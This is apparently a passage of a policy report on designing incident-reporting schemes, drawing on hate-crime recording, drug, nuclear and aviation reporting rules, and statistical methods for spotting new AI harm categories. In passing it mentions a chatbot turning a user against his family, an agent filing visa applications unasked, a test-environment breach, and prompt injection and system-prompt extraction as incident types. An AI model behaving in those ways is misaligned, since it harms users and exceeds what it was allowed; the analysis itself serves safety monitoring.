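In April 1993 a group of white youths stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, to death in south London. The police bungled the investigation, and Sir William Macpherson's inquiry recommended in 1999 that they treat an incident as racist if the victim or anyone else perceived it that way. The College of Policing's *Responding to hate* applies similar definitions to religion, sexual orientation, disability and transgender identity. Prosecutors still have to prove hostility in court, since the victim's perception determines only what the police record.

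This rule removes the first officer's judgement about motive, the point at which an American case is most likely to drop out of the count. An English officer should record a hate crime if the victim thinks the man who pulled off the turban was biased, even if the officer doubts it. Police in England and Wales recorded about 140,000 hate crimes in the year to March 2024, while American agencies reported 11,679 incidents in 2024, in a country with more than five times the population. The comparison is rough because the two systems count different offences, but England is unlikely to be many times more hateful.

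Recording in England also improved with time. A British police audit, which the NSW Special Commission of Inquiry (2022) in Australia published as an exhibit, compared police records with the national crime survey. The comparison suggested that the police recorded one in six hate crimes in 2009 and one in two by 2019. The auditors thought better reporting might partly explain an apparent fall in police performance, because the additional crimes may have been harder to solve.

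### Goths in Manchester, women in Nottinghamshire

English police forces can add local hate crime categories without new legislation. In 2007 teenagers in Lancashire beat Sophie Lancaster to death because she and her boyfriend dressed as goths. After a campaign by her mother, Greater Manchester Police began in 2013 to record attacks on members of "alternative subcultures", such as goths and punks, as hate crimes. In 2016 Nottinghamshire Police became the first force to record misogyny as a hate crime. Its definition included street harassment that was often legal.

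Local categories let a police force find out whether people will use a label before the whole country adopts it. But they also make it impossible to compare places within the national totals, because a stranger's harassment of a woman could be recorded in Nottingham but might not be in the next county.

The two experiments ended differently. The Home Office's summary of the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), lists sex, disability, sexual orientation and transgender identity among the grounds that can make certain offences aggravated, with higher penalties. It does not list alternative subcultures. Legal Futures' *The overlooked hate crime reform in Crime & Policing Act* describes including sex as going against expert advice, because specialists had doubted that hate crime law was the right way to deal with misogyny. If the police add sex to the national hate crime figures, the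 total will jump and will no longer be comparable with earlier years.

### Should the police record what is not a crime?

Macpherson wanted the police to record non-crimes as well as crimes, according to the NPCC and College of Policing's *Review of non-crime hate incidents Terms of Reference*. A non-crime hate incident is an event, such as an insult in the street, that breaks no law but that somebody perceives as hostile to a protected group. Recording these incidents is similar to near-miss reporting for AI, except that the record is usually about a private individual.

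Baroness Lawrence, Stephen's mother, defended the practice in the House of Lords. She argued that verbal abuse led to her son's murder, and that without a record the police have "no way of tracking back" once words turn into violence (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Baroness Lawrence of Clarendon contributions*, 2026). Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer who wanted to abolish the category, replied that the police should keep recording remarks that serious, but not trivial ones. She answered that nobody can tell which remarks are serious until the violence comes. This makes any threshold based on seriousness hard to apply, because the purpose of early records is to find out what was serious.

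*Non-Crime Hate Incidents* (2024), by the British think tank Policy Exchange, argues that the records waste police time, damage people's job prospects when the police disclose them to employers, and discourage lawful speech. It also cites inspectors who found errors in 25% of the files they examined. Baroness Fox, another peer, feared that officers who believed any speech could lead to violence would end up policing all speech.

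The argument about time is weak. Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Lord Herbert of South Downs contributions* records the chair of the College of Policing quoting London's police commissioner, who said these incidents make up 0.05% of the calls his force responds to. The argument about individuals is much stronger, because a person can acquire a police record on a stranger's word, without having broken any law and without a trial in which to dispute it.

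Harry Miller, a former police officer, took that argument to court. In 2019 Humberside Police recorded a non-crime hate incident against him over tweets about transgender people, and an officer went to his workplace. The High Court ruled in 2020 that the force had unlawfully interfered with his freedom of expression, but upheld the national guidance. In December 2021 the Court of Appeal found the guidance itself unlawful, because recording incidents on perception alone was likely to deter people from lawful speech and the guidance had too few safeguards. The court did not ban police from recording such incidents.

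The government responded with a statutory code in June 2023. According to the College of Policing, the code allowed police to include personal data only if an event presented a real risk of significant harm or of a future crime. This was a sensible compromise. An anonymous entry can show that abuse is increasing on one street, and nobody loses a job over it. But it can't show that the same man was behind each incident, which is what Baroness Lawrence wanted the records to do. The code also didn't settle the matter in practice. *Police are incorrectly recording too many non-crime hate incidents, watchdog warns* (Attenborough, 2024) cites research by the Free Speech Union, a campaign group, which found that the number of incidents had risen since Parliament acted to reduce it.

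London's Metropolitan Police stopped investigating non-crime hate incidents in October 2025, according to The Independent. On 31 March 2026 ministers announced that they would scrap the category. The Home Office's *Government response to non-crime hate incidents final report* blames unclear guidance, social media and inconsistent practice between forces. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) dates the Act, which repeals the 2023 code, to 29 April. Only some of the Act's provisions took effect in June. Lord Young had proposed banning the category so that forces could not revive it under another name, but the Home Office's summary of the Act lists no such ban. In early July the College of Policing's *Hate crime* guidance still described the 2023 code.

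The government aims to have the new system fully in place by the end of 2026. Specially trained staff will decide whether each report has a genuine policing purpose. The College of Policing's *Major reforms for police hate incident recording* (2026) adds that forces will keep these incidents out of the crime database and will no longer call anyone in them a "suspect" or a "victim". When a report meets that test, police will file it as antisocial behaviour with a searchable "prejudice qualifier", according to a summary of the Home Affairs Committee's *Letter from the Minister of State for Policing and Crime* (2026).

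That qualifier is an extra field much like the American one, and it should keep the more serious incidents easy to find. But in announcing the reforms, neither the Home Office nor the College mentioned keeping an anonymous count of the reports that staff turn away. Without one, repeated complaints would go unrecorded, as they would in an AI database whose editor doesn't log refusals.

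## How do medicine, aviation and nuclear safety make room for the unexpected?

Victims of stalking, image abuse and anti-Sikh attacks waited years for a category. Regulators of drugs, aircraft and nuclear power have tried to prepare for harms that nobody has listed yet. American drug trials and nuclear plants must report certain events partly because those events are new. European aviation law and a reporting system run by NASA let people describe whatever worries them. The World Health Organization (WHO) keeps unassigned codes ready for diseases that doctors have not yet encountered.

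### Drug trials: being off the list is a reason to report

A company that tests a new drug usually gives the trial's doctors an "investigator brochure", which describes the drug's known risks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule *IND safety reporting*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires the company to report any serious and unexpected reaction if there is evidence that the drug caused it. A reaction is unexpected if the brochure omits it. Being missing from the brochure therefore helps make a reaction reportable, whereas under the state AI laws an event that fits none of the listed definitions need not be reported.

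A company can't escape the duty by listing risks vaguely, because a reaction also counts as unexpected if it is "not listed at the specificity or severity that has been observed". If the brochure mentions only hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, the company must treat the tissue death as unexpected. The same applies if doctors know that related drugs cause a reaction but the brochure does not link it to this drug.

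The company decides whether a reaction must be reported, and then has 15 days to tell the FDA and every doctor testing the drug. If an unexpected reaction is fatal or life-threatening, it has seven days from first receiving the information, so it can't gain time by delaying the decision. It must also analyse the new reaction alongside its earlier reports of similar ones, which makes it harder to dismiss a series of odd cases one at a time.

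The rule requires more evidence of causation for common events than for rare ones. One case is enough for a rare event that drugs are known to cause, such as a severe liver injury. For events that are common among the trial's patients anyway, the company must find that they happen more often in people taking the drug than in a comparison group. A single heart attack in a trial of elderly patients might therefore go unreported, even if the drug caused it.

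Once the company has listed a reaction, further cases no longer count as unexpected. But it must still report any clinically important increase in how often a serious reaction occurs.

### Nuclear plants: "an unanalyzed condition"

Before a nuclear reactor starts up, engineers analyse how the plant would behave in a range of accidents. Under eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the operator must tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours if the plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". During any event it has reported, the operator must also immediately pass on information about "plant behavior that is not understood", so it may have to report a problem before anyone can explain it.

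Without the words about safety, the trigger would be too broad. For example, two unrelated components might be out of service for maintenance on the same day, a combination that nobody has studied. The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* class this as technically an unanalyzed condition, but call for a report only if the components are functionally related or the situation significantly compromises safety. The NRC also once proposed dropping a broader trigger, for plants "outside the design basis", because it sometimes produced reports of little safety significance.

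The operator uses engineering judgement to decide what qualifies. If the answer isn't obvious, the September 2024 guidelines let the eight-hour reporting period start only when the operator has finished evaluating the problem. The NRC made this change to reduce the number of notices that plants later withdraw. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, for example, reported an unanalyzed condition in September 2013 and retracted it eight weeks later, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 1, 2013* (2013). The change saves work, but it permits the kind of delay that Australia complained about after the Medicare breach. Under the guidelines, though, operators should match the effort they put into an evaluation to the possible danger.

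The trigger worked well at Comanche Peak, a Texas nuclear plant, in 2013. NRC inspectors had found wires without fuses at another plant, Davis-Besse, carrying readings from its batteries to meters in the control room. A fire that damaged the wires could overheat them and start a second fire elsewhere, possibly among the equipment needed to shut down the reactor safely. An NRC official raised the problem at an industry meeting that September, and engineers at Comanche Peak checked their own wiring. They notified the NRC on 8 October and began fire patrols, according to *Unanalyzed Condition Under 10CFR50 Appendix R, Secondary Fires From Unprotected Ammeter Wiring* (2013), a report by the plant's owner, Luminant.

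Nothing had broken at Comanche Peak and nobody was hurt. The plant's safety analysis had assumed that all such circuits had protection. Further study found that the exact Davis-Besse scenario could not happen there, but that a fire in certain other areas could spread in a similar way. If the engineers had waited for that study, the patrols might have started later.

Another plant, Byron Station in Illinois, reported an unforeseen flaw by a different route. Its safety equipment drew power from the grid on three wires, A, B and C. One relay compared A with B and another compared B with C. The plant would switch to its emergency diesel generators only if both relays detected low voltage. On 30 January 2012 the connection on wire C broke. The first relay still measured a normal voltage, so the safety equipment stayed on the faulty supply and pumps began to cut out. Byron Station's *Unit 2 Loss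 of Normal Offsite Power and Reactor Trip* (2012) explains that the emergency procedures did not cover this situation. The operators took about eight minutes to diagnose the problem and disconnect the supply by hand, after which the generators started.

The plant told the NRC about the shutdown and the power loss the same day, because both were on the list of reportable events. It reported the design flaw separately, four days after the event, as a voluntary notice that might matter to other plants. An NRC email, *Operating Experience regarding Byron Loss-of-offsite-power event* (Feintuch, 2012), reproduces the notice. The field for the legal basis reads "OTHER UNSPEC REQMNT", or other unspecified requirement. In its full report in March, the plant cited four other criteria and left the box for an unanalyzed condition empty, although that phrase seems to describe the flaw well.

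The most important finding from Byron was reported under "other", and in this case the NRC acted on it. It asked the owners of all 104 operating American reactors to describe their electrical designs within 90 days (NRC, 2012). It found that every operating plant except Seabrook was susceptible to the same fault, and it did not close the matter until March 2023.

It could perhaps have started sooner. The NRC (2012) cites a January 2008 report about a broken phase at the Beaver Valley plant that routine tests had failed to reveal. Four years later, Byron's operators faced much the same problem without a procedure. At both Comanche Peak and Byron, the label on the report mattered less than whether someone asked if other plants had the same flaw.

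Byron's first notice also included an assurance that, even in a serious accident, the generators would have restored cooling in time to protect the fuel. According to the March report, this was an initial engineering judgement, not a written analysis, and further work did not support it. Quick reports of new problems are valuable, but any early estimate of how harmless the problem is deserves less trust.

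### European aviation: a list, and a channel for what the list misses

Byron's operators could report the flaw voluntarily. European aviation law requires organisations to provide that option. *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), published by the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, covers both voluntary and mandatory reporting. Article 4 lists events, such as near collisions and fuel problems, that pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and certain other staff must report within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authorities.

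Article 5 also requires every organisation, every member state and the agency itself to have a voluntary system for occurrences that "may not be captured by the mandatory reporting system", and for anything else that the reporter sees as an actual or potential hazard. People who have no duty to report may use it too. The reporter doesn't need to show that the problem is new or name a category for it. However, unless its national authority asks for every report, an employer need only pass on those that may involve a safety risk, and only "in a timely manner". An employer that doesn't understand an unusual report could therefore fail to pass it on.

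The law also lets authorities and companies set up further systems, with the industry or with professional bodies, to collect occurrences that the mandatory and voluntary channels would miss.

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found that every member state had created both mandatory and voluntary reporting channels, but that some organisations had no voluntary system. After the law took effect, airlines and other organisations reported more occurrences than forecast from earlier trends, and the reports were about 10% more complete. The evaluation could not establish that this had prevented accidents. It also found that 11 member states had not properly appointed a body to protect people who report. This gap is serious because staff can avoid a voluntary channel they distrust.

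Most member states do not separate voluntary from mandatory reports in their databases. The law allows this, and it means pilots do not have to work out which system to use. But it discards useful evidence. If authorities marked each report as voluntary or mandatory, a growing number of similar voluntary reports would suggest that the mandatory list needed a new entry.

### Stories first, codes later

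NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System leaves even less for the reporter to classify. A pilot or controller writes an account of what happened, and analysts classify it afterwards. Reporting is voluntary. Wei and Heim attribute the system's success partly to the protection it gives reporters. NASA does not regulate airlines, it removes identifying details from reports, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does regulate them, generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed information that was not available elsewhere.

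If Colin's daughter could report this way, she would not have to choose a category. An analyst could still misclassify her account, but a later analyst could go back to her own words. This takes labour, because somebody has to read the accounts.

The FDA's reports on medical devices show why a written description matters even when the form has categories. The person who files a report chooses a heading such as death, injury or malfunction, but some reports filed under headings other than death describe a patient who died. Searching the descriptions can find deaths that a count by heading misses. Device manufacturers have an interest in which heading is chosen, and they submit about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite.

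AI devices fit these headings even less well. Suppose a hospital buys a new scanner, and the software that looks for tumours in its images starts to miss slightly more of them. The software has not broken down as a pump might, and no single missed tumour reveals the change. A narrative would help only if someone had compared results from before and after the new scanner arrived.

NASA's approach has also failed to spread to railroads, an industry quite close to aviation. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it and had NASA run the system, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined. Some of those later left because they thought it was ineffective. Accepting any kind of report is of little use if the people who could file one don't take part.

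### Codes with nothing in them

The WHO's International Classification of Diseases gives hospitals and registrars a common code for each illness or cause of death. Its tenth edition reserves a block of unassigned codes for new diseases. The WHO used neighbouring codes from this block for lung injury linked to vaping, which American doctors began reporting in large numbers in 2019, and for COVID-19 a few months later.

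A blank code shortens the time between the WHO's decision that a new disease exists and the first usable count, because the classification already has a place for the new entry. By comparison, the FBI needed about two years to start counting anti-Sikh crimes. A blank code doesn't help anyone discover the disease, since a doctor who sees a baffling pneumonia can't use the code until the WHO has recognized the disease and named it.

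The WHO gave COVID-19 two codes, one for laboratory-confirmed cases and another for cases that doctors had diagnosed without identifying the virus. Early in an outbreak, when tests are scarce, this keeps probable cases in the record without mixing them with confirmed ones. An AI incident database could likewise separate cases of a new harm in which someone has examined the chat logs from those that rest on a relative's account.

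Blank codes can't correct earlier records. Deaths from before the WHO assigned the code stay recorded as pneumonia or another diagnosis unless someone reviews the files, so counts for the first months of any new series will be too low.

### Which designs carry over to AI?

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Much of their evidence is relevant to whether these five designs would work for AI, although they did not set out to compare ways of catching new harms.

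| Design | Who judges whether an event is new | Deadline | What an AI version would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected drug reaction | The company running the trial | 15 days from its decision; 7 days from first learning of a death or a threat to life | A specific list of known harms for each model |
| Unanalyzed condition | The plant's operator | 8 hours, sometimes only after an evaluation | A written safety analysis, and inspectors who know it |
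| Mandatory list with a voluntary channel | The reporter, then the employer | 72 hours for the list; none fixed for the rest | Protection for staff, and a record of which channel each report used |
| Narrative first | Analysts who read the accounts | None | A trusted body with enough readers |
| Blank codes | The WHO | None | A shared classification that several databases use |

Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model, which many people who write about AI incident reporting recommend, would transfer easily. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. An aircraft incident usually involves people who work in aviation, whereas a general-purpose model can harm someone in almost any setting. A close relationship between developers and their regulator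 might also make the regulator too sympathetic to the industry.

These are good reasons to doubt that companies would volunteer much. They apply less to a channel for individuals, such as an engineer who has seen a model do something odd. Fear also deters individuals, but the law can reduce it. Wei and Heim cite a survey of healthcare providers in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court.

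Several reporting channels usually catch more incidents than one does. A study of aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife estimated that 91% were reported to the FAA's systems. Most reports came through one system, but at least ten others contributed. Too many channels can make the data hard to combine, as in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of them duplicates.

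The US Coast Guard avoids some of this confusion with its National Response Center, which accepts reports of anything from chemical spills to railway accidents and sends each to the right agency. A similar center for AI would help people who encounter an unfamiliar harm, because they are the least likely to know which agency handles it. Its staff would still need somewhere to send cases that belong to no agency. Colin's estrangement could easily be one, since most of the systems in the review handle either threats to safety or violations of rights, and it is not clearly either.

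The nuclear trigger looks attractive for AI because it doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. The Hugging Face breach would probably have met an AI version of it, if OpenAI's safety analysis had assumed that the test environment would hold. But "unanalyzed condition" is vague enough that a company could dispute whether it applies. When the American road safety regulator was unclear about which documents on safety defects it required, carmakers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers to its questions. One later issued a recall for the problems the regulator had identified.

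Nuclear operators have less freedom to do this, because the NRC keeps resident inspectors at plants and sends others to examine particular systems. Inspectors found the missing fuses at Davis-Besse. No AI regulator has comparable inspectors inside a developer's offices, so for now the carmakers are probably the better guide to how developers would treat a vague duty. A legislature could borrow the nuclear wording, but it would also need to provide for some inspection.

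### Could a system card do the job of a drug's list of reactions?

A rule for reporting unexpected harms needs a record of which harms were expected. For a drug, that record is the investigator's brochure during trials and the label once the drug is on sale. A general-purpose model has no standard list of known harms, and people use it for so many things that a complete list is impossible. The closest equivalent is the system card, which many developers publish with a new model to describe the tests they ran and the risks they found.

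The missing label need not prevent an AI law from using a similar test. The drug rule doesn't need a complete list of risks, since its purpose is to catch whatever the list leaves out. If there is no brochure, the company must compare the reaction with the risk information in its research plan and the rest of its application (eCFR). An AI law could similarly name the system card, the developer's risk assessment and any safety documents the developer has filed with a regulator, and treat a serious harm as unexpected if none of them describes it.

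This would also remove the incentive to assess less, which worried Arnold and Llerena. A developer would have to quickly report every serious case of a harm it had left out of its documents, so a less thorough system card would lead to more reports.

A developer could cheat by writing that its model "may produce harmful or misleading content" and then claiming to have expected any harm at all. The drug rule's test of specificity addresses this, because such a general warning doesn't describe what the chatbot did to Colin, just as a warning about hepatitis doesn't cover the death of liver tissue. Regulators would have to apply the test strictly, though, and probably publish worked examples, as the FDA has done.

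Current documents might not be good enough to supply the list of expected harms. OpenAI's governance framework concentrates on four severe risks, so if the list were drawn from it, many ordinary harms would count as "unexpected". The developer could have to file a large number of reports at first, but the number should fall as it adds well-described harms to its list. It would then report a listed harm only if its rate increased. Each version of a model would also need its own list, because an update can introduce new harms.

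Causation is harder to establish, because suicidal thoughts, loneliness and family quarrels are common among people who have never used a chatbot. The drug rule would generally require a comparison group before such events counted as suspected reactions. A developer has no such group by default, but it could compare users before and after an update, or users who received different versions of a model. Without a comparison, the rule would work best for rare and striking events, such as an agent filing visa applications without being asked.

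The test of seriousness would also exclude some harms. The FDA's definition centres on death, hospital treatment and lasting incapacity, although it includes a "substantial disruption of the ability to conduct normal life functions". A man who stops speaking to his family arguably meets that description, but a developer's lawyers would almost certainly dispute this. The definition also covers other events judged medically important, such as drug dependency. An AI version could likewise list emotional dependence on a chatbot, but only because that harm is already known.

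The greatest difference is that doctors in a drug trial examine their patients, while nobody examines the users of a chatbot. The doctors also know which drug is under test and have a brochure to check against. A developer can use a system card to check whether a reported harm is new, but someone still has to report it, and Colin has no reason to, because he thinks nothing is wrong.

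## How can a scheme find a new kind of harm among its leftovers and give it a category?

If Colin's daughter writes and a coder files her letter under "other", someone still has to notice that other families have described the same thing. Drug regulators, statistical agencies and AI researchers have each developed part of a method for doing this. The parts can be combined into one procedure: keep the reporter's account, track how much ends up under "other", look for concentrations, read and group the cases, draft a definition, test it with two coders, then adopt the category or drop it. The chatbot figures in the worked examples below are invented.

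### Keep the words and watch the leftovers

A scheme can reclassify a report only if it has kept what the reporter wrote. Keeping the coder's reasons also helps. The codebook for *Whose Risks Count?* requires coders to support each label with the shortest passage that states it, copied character for character. If nobody can find the passage in the source, the label is void. For a report filed under "other", the equivalent would be a one-line note on what the coder could not place.

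Coders should also distinguish between the reasons a report fits poorly. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) sorted 6,639 incidents into the risks on a list that security practitioners maintain for software built on language models. They used an "out of scope" label for real harms that are not security flaws in a language model, such as a biased hiring tool. Those reports belong in a different database, so they are not evidence that the list needs a new entry, and neither are garbled reports.

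With those removed, the scheme can track what share of its reports remains under "other". Suppose it filed 65 of this year's 1,000 reports there, or 6.5%, compared with 5% last year. An editor could easily attribute the increase to chance or to a new coder. Even a large problem with one product barely changes the overall share.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug safety staff look for concentrations instead. They take the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular medical condition and divide it by the same share for all other drugs. The result is the *proportional reporting ratio*. An incident scheme could put a type of AI system in place of the drug, and "other" in place of the condition:

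| | Filed under "other" | Filed under a named harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| All other AI systems | 47 | 893 | 940 |

Of the 60 reports on companion chatbots, 18 (30%) are under "other", compared with 47 (5%) of the remaining 940 reports. The share for companion chatbots is six times as high. At the 5% rate, only three of their reports would be under "other".

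The usual thresholds come from Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, who developed the method on Britain's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions. They required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four inner cells of the table depart from what chance alone would produce. With the cells labelled *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right and top to bottom, and *N* for the total, the version in *The role of antipsychotics and other drugs on the development and progression*, a study of a rare drug reaction, is:

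χ² = N(|ad − bc| − N/2)² / [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The invented table gives about 54, so it passes all three tests easily.

Drug safety staff apply the ratio to named reactions, so a high value points to a particular reaction, such as headache. Using it on a leftover class is an extrapolation. A ratio of 6 for "other" shows only that the taxonomy fits companion chatbots badly, and the 18 reports might describe 18 different things. The scheme could run the same screen on other fields, such as the developer, the user's age or whether a relative wrote the report.

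### False alarms, publicity and small numbers

Most results that pass the thresholds are not discoveries. Evans and colleagues applied them to 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. On closer evaluation, 70% were known reactions and 13% were probably effects of the patient's underlying disease. The other 17%, about 80 signals, needed further investigation.

Users' existing circumstances can cause false alarms about an AI product, much as a patient's underlying disease can cause them about a drug. People who have already fallen out with their families may be more likely to take up a companion chatbot, in which case estrangement would be common among users even if the chatbots didn't cause it. Chance also causes false alarms, especially when a scheme screens hundreds of combinations. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study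 of antibiotics, keeps the three thresholds and adds a statistical correction for the number of combinations tested.

Publicity can move the ratio in either direction. Suppose a television documentary about chatbots and family breakdown prompts 40 more reports on companion chatbots, and coders file 30 of them under "other". The share rises to 48 in 100 and the ratio to 9.6, although no chatbot has changed. Suppose instead that news of a suicide prompts 240 reports of physical harm linked to companion chatbots. The original 18 "other" reports are then 18 in 300, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the screen no longer flags them. A wave of reports about a known harm can therefore hide a new one. The ratio for companion chatbots also falls if general-purpose chatbots estrange people from their families too, because reports about this comparison group raise the background share.

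The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) suggests several ways to limit these errors. Analysts can screen subgroups separately, for instance by age or region, though this helps mainly in large databases. They can also follow the ratio over time, which makes it easier to spot a jump that coincides with a news story, or use the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval, which falls when there are few reports. The 95% interval for the companion chatbots runs from about 3.7 to 9.7. A much smaller product with three "other" reports out of ten, against 50 in 1,000 for everything else, would also have a ratio of 6, but its interval would run from about 2.2 to 16. If two of those three reports turned out to be about the same person, the product would no longer have enough cases to pass.

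The agency advises against requiring a very high ratio, because a drug can cause a reaction without making it many times more common. It prefers to raise the minimum number of reports. That is sound advice for limiting false alarms, but a minimum also delays attention to rare and grave harms. The agency therefore keeps a list of "designated medical events", which reviewers look at whatever the statistics show. An incident scheme could treat any report of a death in the same way, though the agency warns that prioritizing every reported death may produce many false alarms.

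No screen of this kind measures risk. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review by drug safety researchers, criticizes the many published studies that treat a high ratio as proof that a drug is dangerous, or a low one as proof that it is safe. The ratio doesn't account for how many people took the drug without trouble. The method is also weak for harms that are already common. Rofecoxib, a painkiller, caused heart attacks, and by one estimate that the review cites, a network of health records could have revealed this about four years before the spontaneous reports did. The method is probably also weak for loneliness and family quarrels, for which surveys or company data might work better.

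### Reading the cases

Somebody now has to read the 18 reports. Two concern unexpected charges and belong under "property loss". Two are too garbled to use. In three, users grieve because an update changed their chatbot's personality. The remaining 11 come from relatives who say that a chatbot turned someone against them. Two of those are from sisters writing about their father, so the 11 reports describe ten cases of what happened to Colin. The three reports about grief may also describe a new kind of harm.

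Someone reading reports can spot a new kind of harm before there is enough data to calculate anything. The same review describes how a doctor called Sutherland reported a "gray pallor" in 1959 in three newborn babies who had received injections of the antibiotic chloramphenicol. All three died. Sutherland published the cases hoping others would report similar observations, and another team confirmed the finding that year. Three cases would only just meet the minimum that Evans and colleagues later set, but a reader recognised the same odd detail in each account.

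Outside researchers often can't search the leftover reports for new kinds of harm because they can't see the full text. The FDA, for example, publishes the coded fields of its drug reports but not the narratives, which contain private medical details, so researchers may have to file a freedom of information request to read them. Chatbot transcripts are at least as private, and a scheme that withholds them will need its own staff to reread the leftover reports.

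### Can a machine do the grouping?

Ten similar letters are much harder to spot among 5,000 than among 18. Software can help by turning each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can then group texts with similar lists, even if they share few words. For example, it could group "Dad won't take my calls" with "my brother has cut us off".

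In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested embeddings on the AI Incident Database. They used 3,805 reports on 815 incidents and had the software rank the incidents by how closely they matched a new report. The right incident was among the top three for 98% of the test reports, compared with 58% for a standard method based on shared words. The best model's score fell to 77% when it used only the reports' titles, which is another reason to keep the full text.

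This strong result applies only to matching reports with known incidents, because every test report belonged to an incident already in the database. If a report described something new, the software would still return the three nearest incidents, much as a hurried coder would pick the nearest class. A scheme could treat a weak best match as a sign of something new, but it would have to test separately whether that works.

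Better evidence on leftovers comes from outside AI. *Enhancing Traffic Accident Classifications* (2025) grouped police accident descriptions from Munich by meaning and had a language model classify accidents for comparison with the human labels. Both methods showed that many cases under "other accidents" involved damage to parked vehicles. Such accidents were already familiar, but the total for "other accidents" had not shown how many of the cases were alike.

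Language models can also propose the categories themselves. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which sorts the mistakes that language models make, instructs a model to stay under a maximum number of categories, to avoid overlap and not to "invent categories that are not in the data". These instructions are sensible, but the maximum could hide rare harms, since the easiest way to stay under it is to merge small groups into large ones. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) warns that there is no single correct grouping, that different methods reveal different patterns, and that models may give plausible but wrong explanations. A prudent scheme would run the grouping several times with different settings, keep the groups that recur, and have a person read the original reports in each.

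*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) mentions two studies that built categories from AI incident data in this way, one on ethical issues in different applications and another on which AI tasks tend to fail in which ways. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues studied how organisations and others respond to incidents. They started from an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk and added four categories, including legal action and denial. The subcategories they added account for 37% to 42% of all the labels they assigned, depending on the database. The original taxonomy described what organisations should do to reduce risk, which may be why it had no category for denial. Taxonomies of harm drawn from the risk literature could have similar gaps.

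### Writing a definition that could fail

The scheme can now draft a provisional definition of the harm in the ten letters. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* offers a four-part template that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, what event counts as the harm, and what period is covered. For Colin's case, this might be: "Each year, how many adults who use a companion chatbot every week cut off contact with a relative or close friend after the chatbot repeatedly disparaged that person?"

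This draft definition excludes teenagers, people who see their families less but haven't stopped altogether, and anyone whose chatbot flattered them without criticising others. To check whether a draft is too narrow, the framework suggests counting the reports that meet every part of the definition and those that meet only some. If ten reports match fully and 40 match partly, the definition is probably too narrow, and the scheme might drop the word "adults".

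The definition also needs rules for overlaps with existing categories. *Whose Risks Count?* gives its coders a list of such rules to apply in a fixed order. The coders first ask whether a person deliberately used the AI to do harm or the system misbehaved by itself, then turn to finer distinctions. Without a fixed order, two coders could apply the same rules to the same report and reach different answers.

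Some overlaps between categories show that one of them should not exist. The European Medicines Agency treats two medical terms as synonyms if someone reporting on a single patient without a specialist's help could not be expected to know which to use. By that test, "estrangement caused by a chatbot" and "social isolation caused by a chatbot" should probably be one category, at least until coders have seen enough cases to tell them apart.

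### What two coders can reveal

The next step is double coding, in which two people independently apply the draft to the same reports. Suppose they each decide whether the new category applies to 100 reports. Both say yes to 12 and no to 74, one coder alone says yes to another eight, and the other alone says yes to the remaining six. They agree on 86 reports, but they would agree on many of them even if they assigned their yeses at random, because most of the 100 obviously have nothing to do with estrangement.

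Cohen's kappa, the unweighted form of the measure in MIT's pilot, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

One coder said yes to 20% of the reports and the other to 18%. By chance, they would both say yes 3.6% of the time (0.20 × 0.18) and both say no 65.6% of the time (0.80 × 0.82), for a total chance agreement of 69.2%. With observed agreement of 86%, kappa is (0.86 − 0.692)/(1 − 0.692), or about 0.55. This is conventionally called "moderate" agreement, and it is too low for a category whose yearly count people will quote.

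The 14 disagreements are more useful than the score. If most concern people who had quarrelled with their families before they used a chatbot, the definition needs a rule about earlier quarrels. If the letters don't mention when the quarrel began, rewording the definition won't help, and the scheme should add a question about this to its form. Coders who understand the definition in the same way may still disagree about, for example, how much contact a grown man owes his daughter. Paeth and colleagues attribute part of the variation among the Georgetown taxonomy's coders to their different cultural and personal experiences. After revising the draft, the scheme should test it on new reports, because the coders have already discussed the old ones.

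Lambros and Wilson found that the accuracy of labels depended on how cleanly a category's definition separated it from its neighbours. Three language models voted on the category of each incident, and a human reviewer checked a sample, judging each text before seeing the models' votes. For prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text a model reads, 93% of the labels were right. For weaknesses in the embeddings that a system uses to look up information, only 13% were. Accuracy was also low, at 31%, for attacks that expose a system's hidden instructions. Attackers often do this to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents belong to both categories. Letting coders choose two labels could solve this problem, which a sharper definition can't.

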